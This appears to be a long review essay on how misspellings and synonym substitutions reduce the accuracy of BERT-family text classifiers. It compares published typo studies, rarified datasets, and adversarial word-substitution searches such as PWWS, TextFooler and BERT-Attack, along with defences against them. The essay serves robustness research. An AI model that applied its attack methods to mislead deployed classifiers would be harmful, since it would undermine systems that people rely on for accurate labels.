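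The classifier probably does better on texts with both kinds of damage because of how the program selects words. It selects a second word only if the classifier can still answer correctly without the first. In the example about smart people, suppose it selected "answers" first and "often" second. The classifier was right with "answers" masked, so recognizing "ofttimes" may be enough for a correct answer. Recognizing "ansers" may also be enough, because masking "often" alone did less harm than masking "answers" alone. An item with one replaced word gives the classifier only one chance. If it recognized each substitute half the time, independently of the others, it would get 50% of the items with one replacement right and 75% of those with two. Items with both kinds of damage always have at least two replacements, while many of the others have one. The real difference is probably smaller than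 this, because a misread word can do more harm than a missing one.

BERT's overall scores all lie between its two subset scores, so we can't tell from them whether it has the same advantage on items with both alterations. Those items count towards both subset averages and bring them closer together, so the difference in accuracy between items with only misspellings and those with only synonyms may be larger than the difference in the table. For instance, if 80% of the DBPedia items contained a misspelling and 50% a synonym, BERT's scores would imply an accuracy of 41% on items with only misspellings and 62.5% on items with only synonyms, a difference of 21.5 points, compared with 11.6 between the subsets.

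### A test made for one model

BERT and RoBERTa were tested on different versions of MNLI, so RoBERTa's higher score (67.3% against 50.5%) doesn't show that it handles rare words better. Each version contains texts that the model being tested had labelled correctly, with the words it relied on replaced. Schick and Schütze warn that a rarified dataset isn't suitable for comparing the baseline model used to build it with an entirely different model. They designed it to compare different vectors for rare words within the same model, where the dependence on the baseline does no harm.

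The comparison would still be unfair if both models were tested on BERT's version. RoBERTa may rely on other words in the same texts, so the replacements might lower its accuracy less. It would also get some of the original texts wrong, so its score before substitution would no longer be 100%.

Phang and colleagues measured how much such a choice of model can distort a comparison. They applied an existing method, which repeatedly removes the test items that are easy for a given model, to four datasets, using 18 different models for the filtering. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI validation set, but none scored above 45% on the items left after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking of the models changed with the model used for filtering, and a model did especially badly on items filtered with the same pretrained model. Their method selects whole items and doesn't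 alter words, so the size of these effects doesn't carry over to rarification, but both methods build one model's weaknesses into the test.

Phang and colleagues also found that filtering left a disproportionate number of items on which human annotators disagreed. Rarification may have a similar bias towards borderline cases, even though it drops every item the baseline gets wrong. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.51 and another label 0.49, masking almost any word can change the answer, and so can substituting a good synonym. A wrong answer on such an item is therefore weak evidence that the classifier handles the substitute poorly.

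### Whether the labels still hold

The test is valid only if the label is still correct after the substitution. Some substitutes seem to meet this condition but are odd in other ways. In one item, "excellent" merlot became "fantabulous" merlot, a word that a person can probably work out from its parts. Another item used "histrion", a rare word for an actor that a person might need to look up. Failing on such words is a limitation of a classifier, but it won't often matter to users.

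Synonyms with the wrong meaning are a more serious problem. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined 26,600 replacements that an adversarial method had taken from WordNet to mislead a BERT classifier on AG's News. Only 20.2% were synonyms of the original word in the sense it had in the text. Another 75.4% were synonyms of the word in a different sense, as when "urge" replaces "recommend" in "I highly recommend it". In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) showed people 100 replacements made by the same method, each with some of the surrounding text, and asked how much they agreed that the change preserved the meaning. Only 13% of the replacements had an average rating above "somewhat agree".

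Rarified datasets should be much better than adversarial ones. The adversarial method draws on all the senses of a word and keeps trying substitutes until the classifier errs, which favours bad synonyms. Schick and Schütze used only the most frequent sense and picked substitutes at random. But in an evaluation reported in *The Role of Conceptual Relations in Word Sense Disambiguation*, always choosing WordNet's first, most frequent sense was right only 70% of the time. If that rate applied to the rarified datasets, 30% of synonyms would have the wrong sense, and an item with two synonyms would have a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) of having both right. The share of wrong labels would be lower, because a bad synonym often leaves the label correct, as in "I highly urge it", which is bad English but still sounds like praise.

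When a substitute changes the meaning, the test can penalise a classifier for interpreting the new word correctly. Suppose the substitute turns a true statement about the first sentence of an MNLI pair into a false one. A classifier that interprets the new word correctly will label the pair a contradiction, which the test will count as an error, while a classifier that treats the new word like the old one will be marked correct. A rarified dataset therefore measures how well a model recovers the original word's effect on the answer, which is the same as understanding the altered text only if the substitute preserves the meaning.

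Human readers could have settled how often this happens, but Schick and Schütze report no such check, so we don't know what accuracy a careful person would reach. It may be well below 100%. They also don't report whether the misspellings look like ones people would make. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) includes such a check, in which human judges and a language model rated sentences with generated typos as natural or unnatural. The human ratings of naturalness fell as the share of typos rose.

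Checking the labels now would mean rebuilding the datasets. Schick published the method's code under the name timoschick, in a repository titled *BERTRAM (BERT for Attentive Mimicking)*. Its description lists the training code and two pretrained models, but not the rarified datasets or a program for making them. Because the procedure picks substitutes at random, anyone who repeats it will get somewhat different test items.

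## How much accuracy misspellings cost

Every misspelling in the rarified datasets replaces a word that the classifier relied on, whereas many ordinary typing errors occur in words that have no bearing on the label. BERT's scores of 46% to 55% on the misspelling subsets therefore don't show how much ordinary typing errors reduce accuracy. Published estimates of the accuracy lost to one misspelled word range from about 2 percentage points to more than 30, partly because researchers chose which words to misspell in different ways.

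The most recent figures come from Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, though the models they tested are old. They fine-tuned BERT base and RoBERTa on 24,000 correctly spelled examples each from SST-2 and MNLI, then tested them on clean and misspelled versions of the same texts. The misspellings came from MulTypo, a program introduced in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. MulTypo sets the number of typos as a share of the number of words, so at a rate of 5%, a 20-word sentence gets one typo. It picks longer words more often, and in each chosen word it replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds a letter, drops one or swaps two.

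| Typos per 100 words | BERT, SST-2 | RoBERTa, SST-2 | BERT, MNLI | RoBERTa, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.3% | 93.9% | 76.2% | 83.2% |
| 5 | 89.9% | 93.3% | 73.7% | 81.2% |
| 10 | 87.5% | 91.6% | 69.0% | 77.4% |
| 20 | 84.2% | 89.0% | 65.5% | 72.8% |
| 40 | 73.5% | 86.1% | 58.1% | 67.2% |

On SST-2, BERT loses 2 to 2.4 points for each typo per 20 words, and the loss grows almost in proportion to the number of typos. Even careless writers seldom make 40 typos in 100 words, so the rows for 5 and 10 matter most in practice. RoBERTa loses much less than BERT on SST-2 but nearly as much on MNLI. This may be because an MNLI label depends on comparing two sentences, and one word often decides the comparison. (The clean MNLI scores are low because the models trained on only a small part of the dataset.)

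Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for newer encoders such as DeBERTa (2020) or ModernBERT (2024). Tao and colleagues included DeBERTa in their noise tests, but they measured sentence similarity, not classification accuracy.

### Which word is misspelled

Suppose two words in a 20-word film review decide its label, say "tedious" and "lifeless". A typo in a randomly chosen word affects one of them one time in ten, while someone who picks the word deliberately misspells one of them every time. If misspelling a decisive word changes the classifier's answer half the time, and misspelling any other word never does, random typos lower accuracy by 5 points and deliberate ones by 50.

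Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) measured this difference in *Adv-BERT*, using BERT base and 872 sentences from film reviews. They ranked the words by gradient, which is how strongly a small change in each token's vector would affect the classifier's error. The classifier's answer depends most on the words with large gradients.

In tests by Sun and colleagues, BERT labelled 92.9% of the clean sentences correctly. One typo in the word with the largest gradient reduced its accuracy to 69.0%, while one in the word with the smallest gradient reduced it only to 91.7%. Even ten typos in words with small gradients reduced it only to 83.9%. One typo in a randomly chosen word lowered accuracy by 6.8 points.

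The loss from a chosen word was therefore about three and a half times the loss from a random one. The ratio was ten in the example, and it is smaller here partly because real sentences don't divide neatly into decisive and irrelevant words. The random condition was also harsher than its name suggests. The published procedure tries several typos for each word and stops as soon as one changes the classifier's answer, so it seems that the word was chosen at random but the typo was not. With ten typos in random words, accuracy fell to 39.3%, well below the 50% or so that a classifier would get by guessing, so the typos must have been selected for misleading the model.

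Typos selected against one model do less harm to another. Sun and colleagues altered sentences to mislead BERT, then tested an older type of classifier, built on GloVe vectors, on the same sentences. One typo per sentence lowered the older classifier's accuracy from 85.4% to 79.0%, compared with 70.3% for BERT in this comparison. This doesn't show that the older classifier is more robust in general, because nobody had searched for the typos that would hurt it most.

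The typos that hurt BERT most are also harder for people to spot. Ten people had three seconds per sentence to look for typos in 100 altered sentences. When each sentence had five typos, they noticed something wrong in about 41 sentences if the typos were in words with small gradients, but in only 19 if they were in words with large gradients. Sun and colleagues suggest that readers know very common words so well that an error in one stands out. "Ut's a charming and often affecting journey" looks odd, for example, but the typo didn't change BERT's answer. A quick proofread may therefore remove the harmless typos and leave the harmful ones. The experiment didn't test whether people could still understand the sentences.

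### The kind of error

Sun and colleagues found that adding a letter reduced accuracy the least and hitting a wrong key reduced it the most. An added letter can leave the familiar token in place, as when "apple" becomes "applee", while a wrong key can produce a string that hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, such as "9wn" for "own".

Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, found smaller differences between types of edit. They tested ELMo, a 2018 model that builds its word vectors from characters, and the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, a 2019 model trained to predict words in varying orders. The tasks included sorting questions from the TREC dataset into 50 types and judging the sentiment of film reviews. They fine-tuned the models on clean text and made one change to each test item.

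On the film reviews, adding a letter lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 94.0% to 79.3%, and hitting a wrong key lowered it to 75.1%. BERT's accuracy fell from 92.2% to between 75.5% and 78.3%, depending on the edit. Swapping two letters lowered XLNet's accuracy more than hitting a wrong key did. TREC has 500 test questions, so the standard error of a score near 77% is almost 2 points, and much of the variation between edits there could be due to chance.

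Changing the case of letters lowered accuracy about as much as a typo, though a reader would hardly count it as an error. When Moradi and Samwald changed the case of a word, as in "How many hearts does an OCTOPUS have?", BERT's score on TREC fell from 90.4% to 78.3%. They used the version of BERT that distinguishes capitals, and its tokenizer treats "OCTOPUS" and "octopus" as different strings. Sun and colleagues used a version that converts all text to lowercase first, so this change does not affect it.

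ELMo lost less accuracy than the other three models. On TREC, it lost an average of 8.8 points across all the changes to letters, compared with 17.1 for RoBERTa. But ELMo started from a lower score (84.8% against 93.1%), so both models averaged about 76% on the damaged questions.

### RoBERTa's loss of 30 points

Scores fell most in Moradi and Samwald's experiments when they replaced words in the test items with common misspellings, such as "florescent" for "fluorescent", from a list compiled by Wikipedia editors. RoBERTa's score fell from 93.1% to 60.5% on TREC and from 94.0% to 64.0% on the film reviews, losses of 32.6 and 30 points. BERT lost about the same, and ELMo lost 23 points on each.

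These two figures, often cited in discussions of RoBERTa's fragility, apply to the listed misspellings and not to typos in general. A single random edit to a letter lowered RoBERTa's score by 12 to 19 points on the same two tasks. Moradi and Samwald don't explain why the listed misspellings did so much more harm. One likely reason is that people mostly misspell long or unusual words, which tend to reveal more about a text's content. In "What kind of gas is in a fluorescent bulb?", a random edit may change "what" or "kind", whereas the listed misspelling is of "fluorescent".

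Changes in meaning can't explain losses this large. Twenty people compared the original texts with a sample of the changed ones, which covered all the kinds of letter changes and a few mild changes to words. On average, they judged that 94% of the sample was understandable and had kept its meaning.

Even so, the losses from random edits look too high. On film reviews, one random edit lowered BERT's accuracy by 14 to 17 points. Sun and colleagues measured a loss of less than half that, 6.8 points, even though their procedure searched for harmful typos. Tang and colleagues found a loss of only 2.4 points at a rate of one typo per 20 words. The studies used different versions of BERT and different rules for choosing words, but neither difference obviously explains such a large gap.

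The small effect of further edits is also puzzling. Averaged over all the changes to letters, BERT lost 17.4 points on film reviews with one change per text and only 21.3 with up to four. If each change had an independent chance of hitting an important word, four should have lowered accuracy much more than one. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the loss from typos in random words grew from 6.8 points with one typo to 25.8 with four. The figures from Tang and colleagues are therefore a better guide to the loss from an occasional typo.

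### Rising error rates and longer texts

In *Noisy Text Data*, Kumar, Makhija and Gupta tested BERT base on IMDb and SST-2 at increasing error rates. The error rate is the share of characters they replaced with neighbours on the keyboard, so a rate of 5% puts an error in about 23% of five-letter words, and a rate of 20% in about 67%. They corrupted both the training and test texts, so BERT had a chance to adapt to the errors.

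Bagla, Kumar and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in a follow-up also called *Noisy Text Data*, using the same kind of errors and version of BERT, plus several other models. Both studies report F1, which combines the share of texts the classifier labels positive that are positive with the share of positive texts it finds. A perfect classifier scores 1. BERT's scores were very different in the two studies.

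| Characters replaced | IMDb, 2020 study | IMDb, 2021 study | SST-2, 2020 study | SST-2, 2021 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 5% | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.79 |

The later study doesn't explain the discrepancy. Its figures seem more credible, because a model trained and tested on the same kind of damaged text should use whatever clues remain, and a review with a third of its words intact usually has some. Fine-tuning may have gone less well in the 2020 study, where BERT scored only 0.89 even on clean SST-2 sentences, whereas its accuracy is usually above 92%. The steep decline on IMDb in that study is therefore weak evidence of how much performance BERT must lose, although performance fell steadily in both studies as errors accumulated.

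In the 2021 study, RoBERTa outscored BERT on IMDb at every error rate, including 0.835 to 0.81 at 20%. On SST-2 it was ahead up to 15% but slightly behind at 20% and 25%. RoBERTa therefore doesn't always do better than BERT on misspelled text, at least when the training text also contains errors.

IMDb reviews tend to repeat their main point, so a single typo almost certainly does less harm in a review than in a single SST-2 sentence. When errors occur at a fixed rate, a longer text has more errors as well as more clues, and the advantage for IMDb in the 2021 study was small. With 10% of characters replaced, BERT lost 0.056 on IMDb and 0.071 on SST-2. With 20% replaced, it lost 0.128 on both.

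BERT's input limit may be one reason why length didn't help more. BERT can process at most 512 tokens at a time, and Tang and colleagues found that 40 typos per 100 words made its inputs almost 30% longer. A long review that would fit if spelled correctly may therefore lose its ending, where reviewers often put their verdict.

### Why topic classifiers lost so little in 2007

In a 2007 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, classifiers lost little accuracy with up to 40% of the words misspelled. This seems to contradict the results above, but the experiment used different texts and classifiers. Sperduti and Moreo describe the texts as Reuters news stories and messages from online discussion groups, sorted by topic. The classifiers counted how often each word occurred and ignored word order.

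One of them, naive Bayes, adds up evidence from separate words. To choose between sport and business, it calculates

log odds = log prior odds + Σ n_w · log(p(w | sport) / p(w | business))

where n_w is the number of times word w occurs in the text, p(w | sport) is its share of the words in sports texts, and the prior odds reflect how common the two topics are. Suppose the topics are equally common and a story contains 20 informative words, each twice as frequent in sports texts as in business texts. The odds in favour of sport are 2 to the power of 20, or about a million to one. If misspellings make 8 of the 20 words unrecognisable, the odds are still 4,096 to one, and the answer stays the same.

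Misspellings do much more damage to a one-sentence film review with only two such words. Its odds start at 4 to 1, and if both words are misspelled, the classifier has no evidence left. With 40% of words misspelled at random, this happens to 16% of such reviews (0.4 × 0.4). Misspellings do less damage to topic classification because a long story about football contains many words that are all evidence for the same topic.

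The older word-count classifiers also typically ignore a misspelling that never occurred in the training texts, whereas BERT splits it into pieces that can push the answer towards a wrong label. Nobody in these studies ran BERT on the 2007 texts, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the classifiers and how much from the task.

### Generated misspellings and real ones

Most of these experiments used misspellings generated by a program, because real ones are hard to collect along with their correct spellings. In studies that compared the two, generated misspellings usually did more harm, but most of those studies didn't test classifiers.

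Sperduti and Moreo describe a 2021 study of question answering in which people retyped questions without being allowed to correct their mistakes. Generated errors did slightly more harm on average than these real ones. In a 2018 study of machine translation, real misspellings inserted into correct sentences also did less damage than generated ones.

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* compares errors generated by two programs. MulTypo takes the keyboard layout into account, while a simpler program makes the same types of edits but ignores the layout. Readers of English judged an average of 10 out of 15 sentences with MulTypo's errors to be natural, but fewer than 5 with the simpler program's. The language models also performed better on text with MulTypo's errors, which the researchers suggest is because their pretraining data contained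 similar typos.

For classification, the evidence is indirect and conflicting. Agarwal and colleagues also tested their classifiers on emails, text messages and call-centre logs, and the classifiers did better on these than on texts with generated errors. They noticed that people repeat the same abbreviations and mistakes, and a classifier can learn a misspelling that recurs. But the texts and labels also differed, so the misspellings may not have caused the difference in performance.

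Moradi and Samwald's results point the other way. Sperduti and Moreo cite RoBERTa's losses of 33 and 30 points as harm from synthetic misspellings, but the misspellings came from the Wikipedia list, which records errors people actually make. They caused roughly twice the loss of one random edit. If that is because the listed words were more informative, the comparison would show that people's errors are concentrated in words that matter, not that real misspellings are harder to understand. That would be just as bad for a classifier's users. A fair comparison would misspell the same word in the same text both ways, and none of these studies did that.

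Real misspellings lower classifiers' accuracy. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) collected typos in five languages from Wikipedia's edit history and inserted them into test sets. All nine multilingual models tested, including one with 13 billion parameters, did worse on the altered texts. Their scores generally fell most on inference tasks like MNLI and least on intent classification, which is identifying what a user wants, such as to book a flight.

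## How much accuracy synonyms cost, and how much of the loss is due to rarity

A fine-tuned RoBERTa base model loses about 6 percentage points of accuracy on IMDb when a program replaces words with random synonyms, and 52 when the program searches for synonyms that make it misclassify the text. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) report both losses in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*. They also measured the losses on SST-2, and compared four ways of choosing the words and their substitutes.

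| Words to replace | Substitutes | IMDb | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.4% | 94.9% |
| Random | Random synonyms | 87.3% | 87.2% |
| Random | Most harmful synonyms | 41.5% | 68.9% |
| Chosen by PWWS | Most harmful synonyms | 41.0% | 57.4% |
| Chosen by a genetic search | Words with similar vectors | 47.7% | 40.8% |

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced the PWWS search. For each word in a text, the program tries all the WordNet synonyms and keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label. It then ranks the words by the size of this drop, with extra weight for words that the classifier's answer depends on, and replaces them in that order until the answer changes. The search is therefore designed to cause a wrong answer with few replacements, and it doesn't check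 that a synonym has the right sense. In *Searching for a Search Method* (2020), a plain greedy search did 2.5% better than PWWS on average.

Most of the accuracy lost on IMDb is due to the choice of synonym. When the words to replace are chosen at random, using the most harmful synonyms instead of random ones lowers accuracy by 45.8 points. Using PWWS's choice of words as well lowers it by only another half point. On SST-2, the choice of synonym lowers accuracy by 18.3 points and the choice of words by another 11.5. A long review has many words to replace, so an attack can succeed without replacing the most important ones, whereas a short sentence may have only one or two that matter. The comparison is inexact because Mozes and colleagues let PWWS replace any number of words but limited the other methods to 20% of each text.

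That limit allows up to 40 random synonyms in a 200-word review. Accuracy still fell by only 6 points, so a single synonym would seldom change the answer. Older classifiers lost more accuracy. A convolutional network, which reads a text through short windows of words, fell from 86.0% to 73.0% on IMDb with random synonyms.

Papers define "random" replacement differently. In Ren and colleagues' version, the program keeps replacing words until the classifier's answer changes, with no limit on how many it replaces, so it is a crude search. With random synonyms, their convolutional network's accuracy on IMDb fell from 86.6% to 45.4%. The two networks differ somewhat, but the stopping rule and the lack of a limit probably explain part of the gap.

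### How rare the substitutes are

Mozes and colleagues counted how often each replaced word and each substitute occurred in the classifier's training texts, and took the natural logarithm of each count. They report the difference as Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect. For RoBERTa, the mean log counts were as follows.

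| Method | IMDb: replaced | IMDb: substitute | d | SST-2: replaced | SST-2: substitute | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random synonyms | 7.6 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Most harmful synonyms | 7.6 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Genetic search | 6.5 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 |

On IMDb, a typical PWWS substitute is about a twelfth as frequent as the word it replaces, since a logarithm of 6.9 corresponds to about 1,000 occurrences and one of 4.4 to about 80. Some substitutes never occur in the training texts. When these are excluded, d for PWWS is still 0.9 on IMDb but only 0.4 on SST-2, so much of the difference on SST-2 comes from words absent from the fine-tuning data.

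The substitutes are consistently rarer than the words they replace because writers mostly use the common word for a thing, so most of its synonyms are less common. Even a random draw produces rare words, so the searches are not the reason. The random synonyms on IMDb are the rarest in the table and do by far the least harm. In the second row, the words to replace are again random and the substitutes are about as rare as in the first row (3.6 against 3.4), yet accuracy is 41.5% instead of 87.3%, a difference that rarity can't explain.

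"Rare" is also defined less strictly here than in the rarified datasets. The 25,000 IMDb training reviews contain about 8 million words, so a word that occurs 80 times in them has a frequency of about 10 per million. At that rate, it would occur some 10,000 times in a billion words of general text, a hundred times the cut-off Schick and Schütze used for their rare synonyms. This conversion is rough because film reviews and encyclopedias use different words, but RoBERTa must have seen many of these substitutes often during pretraining.

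### Swapping the rare words back

Mozes and colleagues used the difference in frequency to build a repair that needs no retraining, called frequency-guided word substitution. A program marks each word in the incoming text whose frequency in the training data is below a threshold. It finds the most frequent word among the marked word's WordNet synonyms and words with similar GloVe vectors, and substitutes it if it is more frequent than the marked word. The classifier then labels the new text. If its confidence in the label it gave the original text falls by more than a set amount, the program also flags the original as tampered with.

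One SST-2 sentence praised "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy". PWWS replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", which changed RoBERTa's prediction from positive to negative. The repair replaced both words with more frequent ones, in this case the original "smart" and "sweet", and the prediction changed back to positive.

On IMDb reviews altered by PWWS, the repair raised accuracy from 41.0% to 75.4%, recovering about two thirds of the accuracy lost to the substitutions. When randomly chosen words were replaced with their most harmful synonyms, it raised accuracy from 41.5% to 85.9%. Random synonyms had lowered accuracy only slightly, and the repair raised it from 87.3% to 91.0%. The repair was less effective on SST-2, where it raised accuracy from 57.4% to 78.2% for PWWS and from 40.8% to 61.7% for the genetic search.

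Unaltered texts contain rare words too, and the repair sometimes replaces them with worse ones. On clean text it lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 0.2 points on IMDb and 1.8 on SST-2. On SST-2 texts altered with random synonyms, the repair gains 2.8 points. If all altered texts were like these, it would raise overall accuracy on SST-2 only if they made up more than about 40% of the input.

### Why the repair doesn't prove that rarity was the cause

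Replacing the rare substitutes with common words restored most of RoBERTa's accuracy, but that doesn't prove that rarity caused the errors. A search finds one particular wording that the classifier happens to get wrong, and almost any further change to that wording may remove the error.

Hauser and colleagues provide evidence for this second explanation. They made eight copies of each text, replaced a random 40% of the words in each copy (apart from very common words such as "the") with similar words, regardless of frequency, and added up the classifier's scores for the copies. They tested this against TextFooler, a search that takes its substitutes from the 50 words with the most similar vectors. TextFooler had changed the answers of an ordinary BERT classifier on 85% of the AG's News items that BERT had labelled correctly. After the random replacements, only 10% were still wrong. The method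 substantially lowered accuracy on clean text, from 94.6% to 87.9%, but the experiment shows that undoing a searched substitution doesn't require more frequent words.

Texts altered by a search also appear to be unusually unstable. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, masked single words in normal and altered texts and measured how far each text's vector moved in RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The vector moved about 1.9 times as far in altered texts, and the ratio was nearly the same whether they masked the words most important to the classifier or random ones. Newer detectors use such signs of instability and outperform the frequency method.

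Mozes and colleagues tested rarity more directly in a preliminary experiment that limited the searches to substitutes as frequent as the words they replaced. The searches then did much less damage, as one would expect if rarity were the cause. But the restriction also left far fewer substitutes to try, and Mozes and colleagues don't treat the result as conclusive.

They were right to be cautious, because a search limited to frequent synonyms has fewer to try and so succeeds less often even if frequency has no effect. Suppose a text has ten replaceable words with five synonyms each, and every synonym has an independent 3% chance of changing the answer, whatever its frequency. If the program replaces one word at a time, a search through all 50 synonyms succeeds on 1 − 0.97^50 = 78% of texts. If only one synonym per word is as frequent as the original, a search limited to those ten succeeds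 on 1 − 0.97^10 = 26%, a fall of two thirds. A fair test would compare the equally frequent synonyms with the same number of rare ones.

Substitutes may also lower accuracy because they are typical of a different label. Hauser and colleagues checked which label's training texts used each word most. On AG's News, 60% of the words that PWWS replaced were most typical of the text's own topic, but only 16% of the substitutes were, less than the 25% expected by chance with four topics. A substitute that is most typical of another topic is evidence for the wrong label, and would mislead even a classifier that only counts words.

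Common substitutes can also do great harm. BERT-Attack chooses substitutes from the words BERT predicts would fit in a given place. On Yelp, a collection of business reviews, its substitutes occurred a median of 3,398 times in the training texts, compared with 4,521 for the words they replaced. It changed 93% of BERT's correct answers, slightly more than PWWS, whose substitutes had a median of 13 occurrences. BERT-Attack has few safeguards against changing the meaning, so some of the new answers may have been right.

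Random substitution therefore shows how much accuracy is lost to rarity better than any search does. It lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 6 to 8 points when up to a fifth of the words were replaced. That loss includes the effect of synonyms with the wrong sense, so rarity can hardly account for more than 6 to 8 points when a program picks words at random.

### The objection that the substitutes are not synonyms

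Replacing "sweet" with "odoriferous" changes what the sentence says about the comedy. A reader could reasonably take the altered sentence for criticism, so perhaps RoBERTa was not wrong to do so. Hauser and colleagues think that almost all the published successes of such searches also change the meaning of the text. They estimate that this was true of between 96% and 99% of the texts that misled BERT.

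They tested four searches on BERT base with 1,000 items each from AG's News and Yelp, and had five people rate each of 100 replacements per search on a seven-point scale. They counted a replacement as valid if its average rating was above "somewhat agree". The share of valid replacements was 24% for TextFooler, 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE, which, like BERT-Attack, uses BERT's predictions.

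Seeing the surrounding words changed people's ratings most for PWWS. Its average rating fell from 3.8, when people saw only the original word and its substitute, to 2.7 when they also saw the context. This agrees with Chiang and Lee's finding that three quarters of PWWS's replacements had the wrong sense. TextFooler has a different problem, which is that few of its candidates are WordNet synonyms of the original word in any sense. Chiang and Lee examined lists of the 30 words with the most similar vectors and found an average of only 1.2 such synonyms per list.

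To get from single replacements to whole texts, Hauser and colleagues assumed that a text keeps its meaning only if every replacement in it is valid, and that replacements are independent. If v is the share of valid replacements and p(i) is the share of successful texts with i replacements, then

share of valid texts = Σ p(i) · v^i

For PWWS, v = 0.13, so a text has a 13% chance of being valid with one replacement, 1.7% with two and 0.2% with three. Weighted by how many words each search replaced, the average chance of a valid text was about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE.

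The assumption of independence probably affects the estimate. Hauser and colleagues argue that it makes their estimate too favorable to the searches, because people are less likely to accept a text with several changes. But good replacements may also cluster in the same texts. If the replacements in a two-word change were always both valid or both invalid, 13% of those texts would be valid, not 1.7%. The estimate of 96% to 99% is therefore less certain than the ratings it is based on, but the ratings alone are evidence against calling these substitutes synonyms.

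Ren and colleagues' test with human readers seems to contradict this. They asked six people to label original texts and texts altered by PWWS, without saying which were which. On IMDb reviews altered to mislead a convolutional network, readers' accuracy fell from 98% to 93%, while the network's fell from 99% to 22%. On AG's News, readers labeled 63.9% of the originals and 58.0% of the altered texts correctly. Hauser and colleagues would reply that people reading a long text don't look closely at a few changed words.

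Both results can be right, because a reader can notice a wrong word in a review and still know whether the reviewer liked the film. If readers label 93% of the altered reviews correctly and the network only 22%, the network has made real errors, even if the substitutes aren't true synonyms. But these errors don't show that the network fails to recognize synonyms, since many of them occur because it responds too strongly to a word that doesn't belong in the text.

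### Training on substituted words

Hauser and colleagues also argue that BERT does badly on such texts because fine-tuning never includes similar ones. To test this, they added altered copies of the training texts to the training data. In each copy, they replaced up to 40% of the words, starting with those that most affected the classifier's error. They chose replacements from words with similar vectors, favouring the less similar ones. After this training, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85% to 52% on AG's News and from 90% to 30% on Yelp. Accuracy on clean text hardly changed.

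Adding the vote over eight randomly altered copies reduced the success rate of every search tested to below 5%. With the vote, accuracy on clean text was 93.8% on AG's News and 96.6% on Yelp, a loss of 0.7 points on each.

The figure of 5% is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. First, Hauser and colleagues had restricted the searches to words with fairly similar vectors, and for PWWS this restriction caused most of the drop in the success rate. On AG's News it lowered the rate from 65% to 16% before any defence was in place, and the training and the vote then lowered it to 2.6%. Second, the searches were run against the classifier alone, without the vote. Someone who could test texts on the complete system might find some that still fool it, and Hauser and colleagues left that question open.

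Their results with stricter rules are more informative about BERT itself. TextFooler is supposed to keep the altered text similar to the original, but it compares each new version with the previous one, so small changes add up. When Hauser and colleagues made it compare every version with the original, TextFooler's success rate against an ordinary BERT classifier fell from 85% to 25% on AG's News and from 90% to 49% on Yelp. With the strictest limits they tried on the similarity of words and texts, the rates were 7.5% and 11%, so BERT withstood about nine in ten searches that could use only close substitutes. The stricter rules also leave the search fewer words to try, so these results don't isolate the effect of meaning.

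### What the objection means for rarified datasets

The estimate of 96% to 99% doesn't apply to rarified datasets, because Schick and Schütze drew their synonyms at random and only from each word's most frequent sense. The objection still partly applies, since that sense is sometimes the wrong one. Like PWWS, rarification also looks for the words that the answer depends on, and a wrong synonym does more damage there than in words that hardly matter.

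This also makes it hard to say how much of BERT's loss on the synonym subset, where it kept only 53% to 62% of its correct answers, is due to rarity. The loss is many times larger than the 6 to 8 points that RoBERTa lost when random words were replaced with random synonyms. The rarified substitutes are much rarer, but they also appear where errors reduce accuracy most, and the models and datasets differ. Separating these causes would require testing a common synonym and a rare one in the same place in the same text, with people confirming that both fit.

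### Changing a single word

Replacing one word is often enough to change a classifier's prediction. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) reports that 17% of TextFooler's successful attacks on BERT changed only one word on AG's News, and 49% did on a set of short film reviews.

Xu and colleagues then tested how much harm each entry in BERT's vocabulary could do. They put the entry in every position in every text and recorded whether the classifier's answer changed for at least one position. This took 197 hours on a graphics processor for AG's News alone. 95% of the entries could change the answer for at least 6.5% of the news items and 12.4% of the film reviews. The most harmful 0.1% could change it for 39% of the news items and 49% of the reviews.

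These figures don't measure sensitivity to synonyms, because the new word could have any meaning. Replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" should change the classifier's answer. Even a neutral word can change it by replacing the only word that expressed an opinion.

For their actual search, Xu and colleagues used the 50 most harmful words and kept a new text only if its vector was still close to the original's. With one replacement per text, this search changed 83% of BERT's correct answers on AG's News and 94% on the film reviews. People judged that the original label still applied to 87% of the altered news items and 93% of the altered reviews, compared with 80% and 69% for TextFooler. Changing fewer words therefore seems to preserve the label better.

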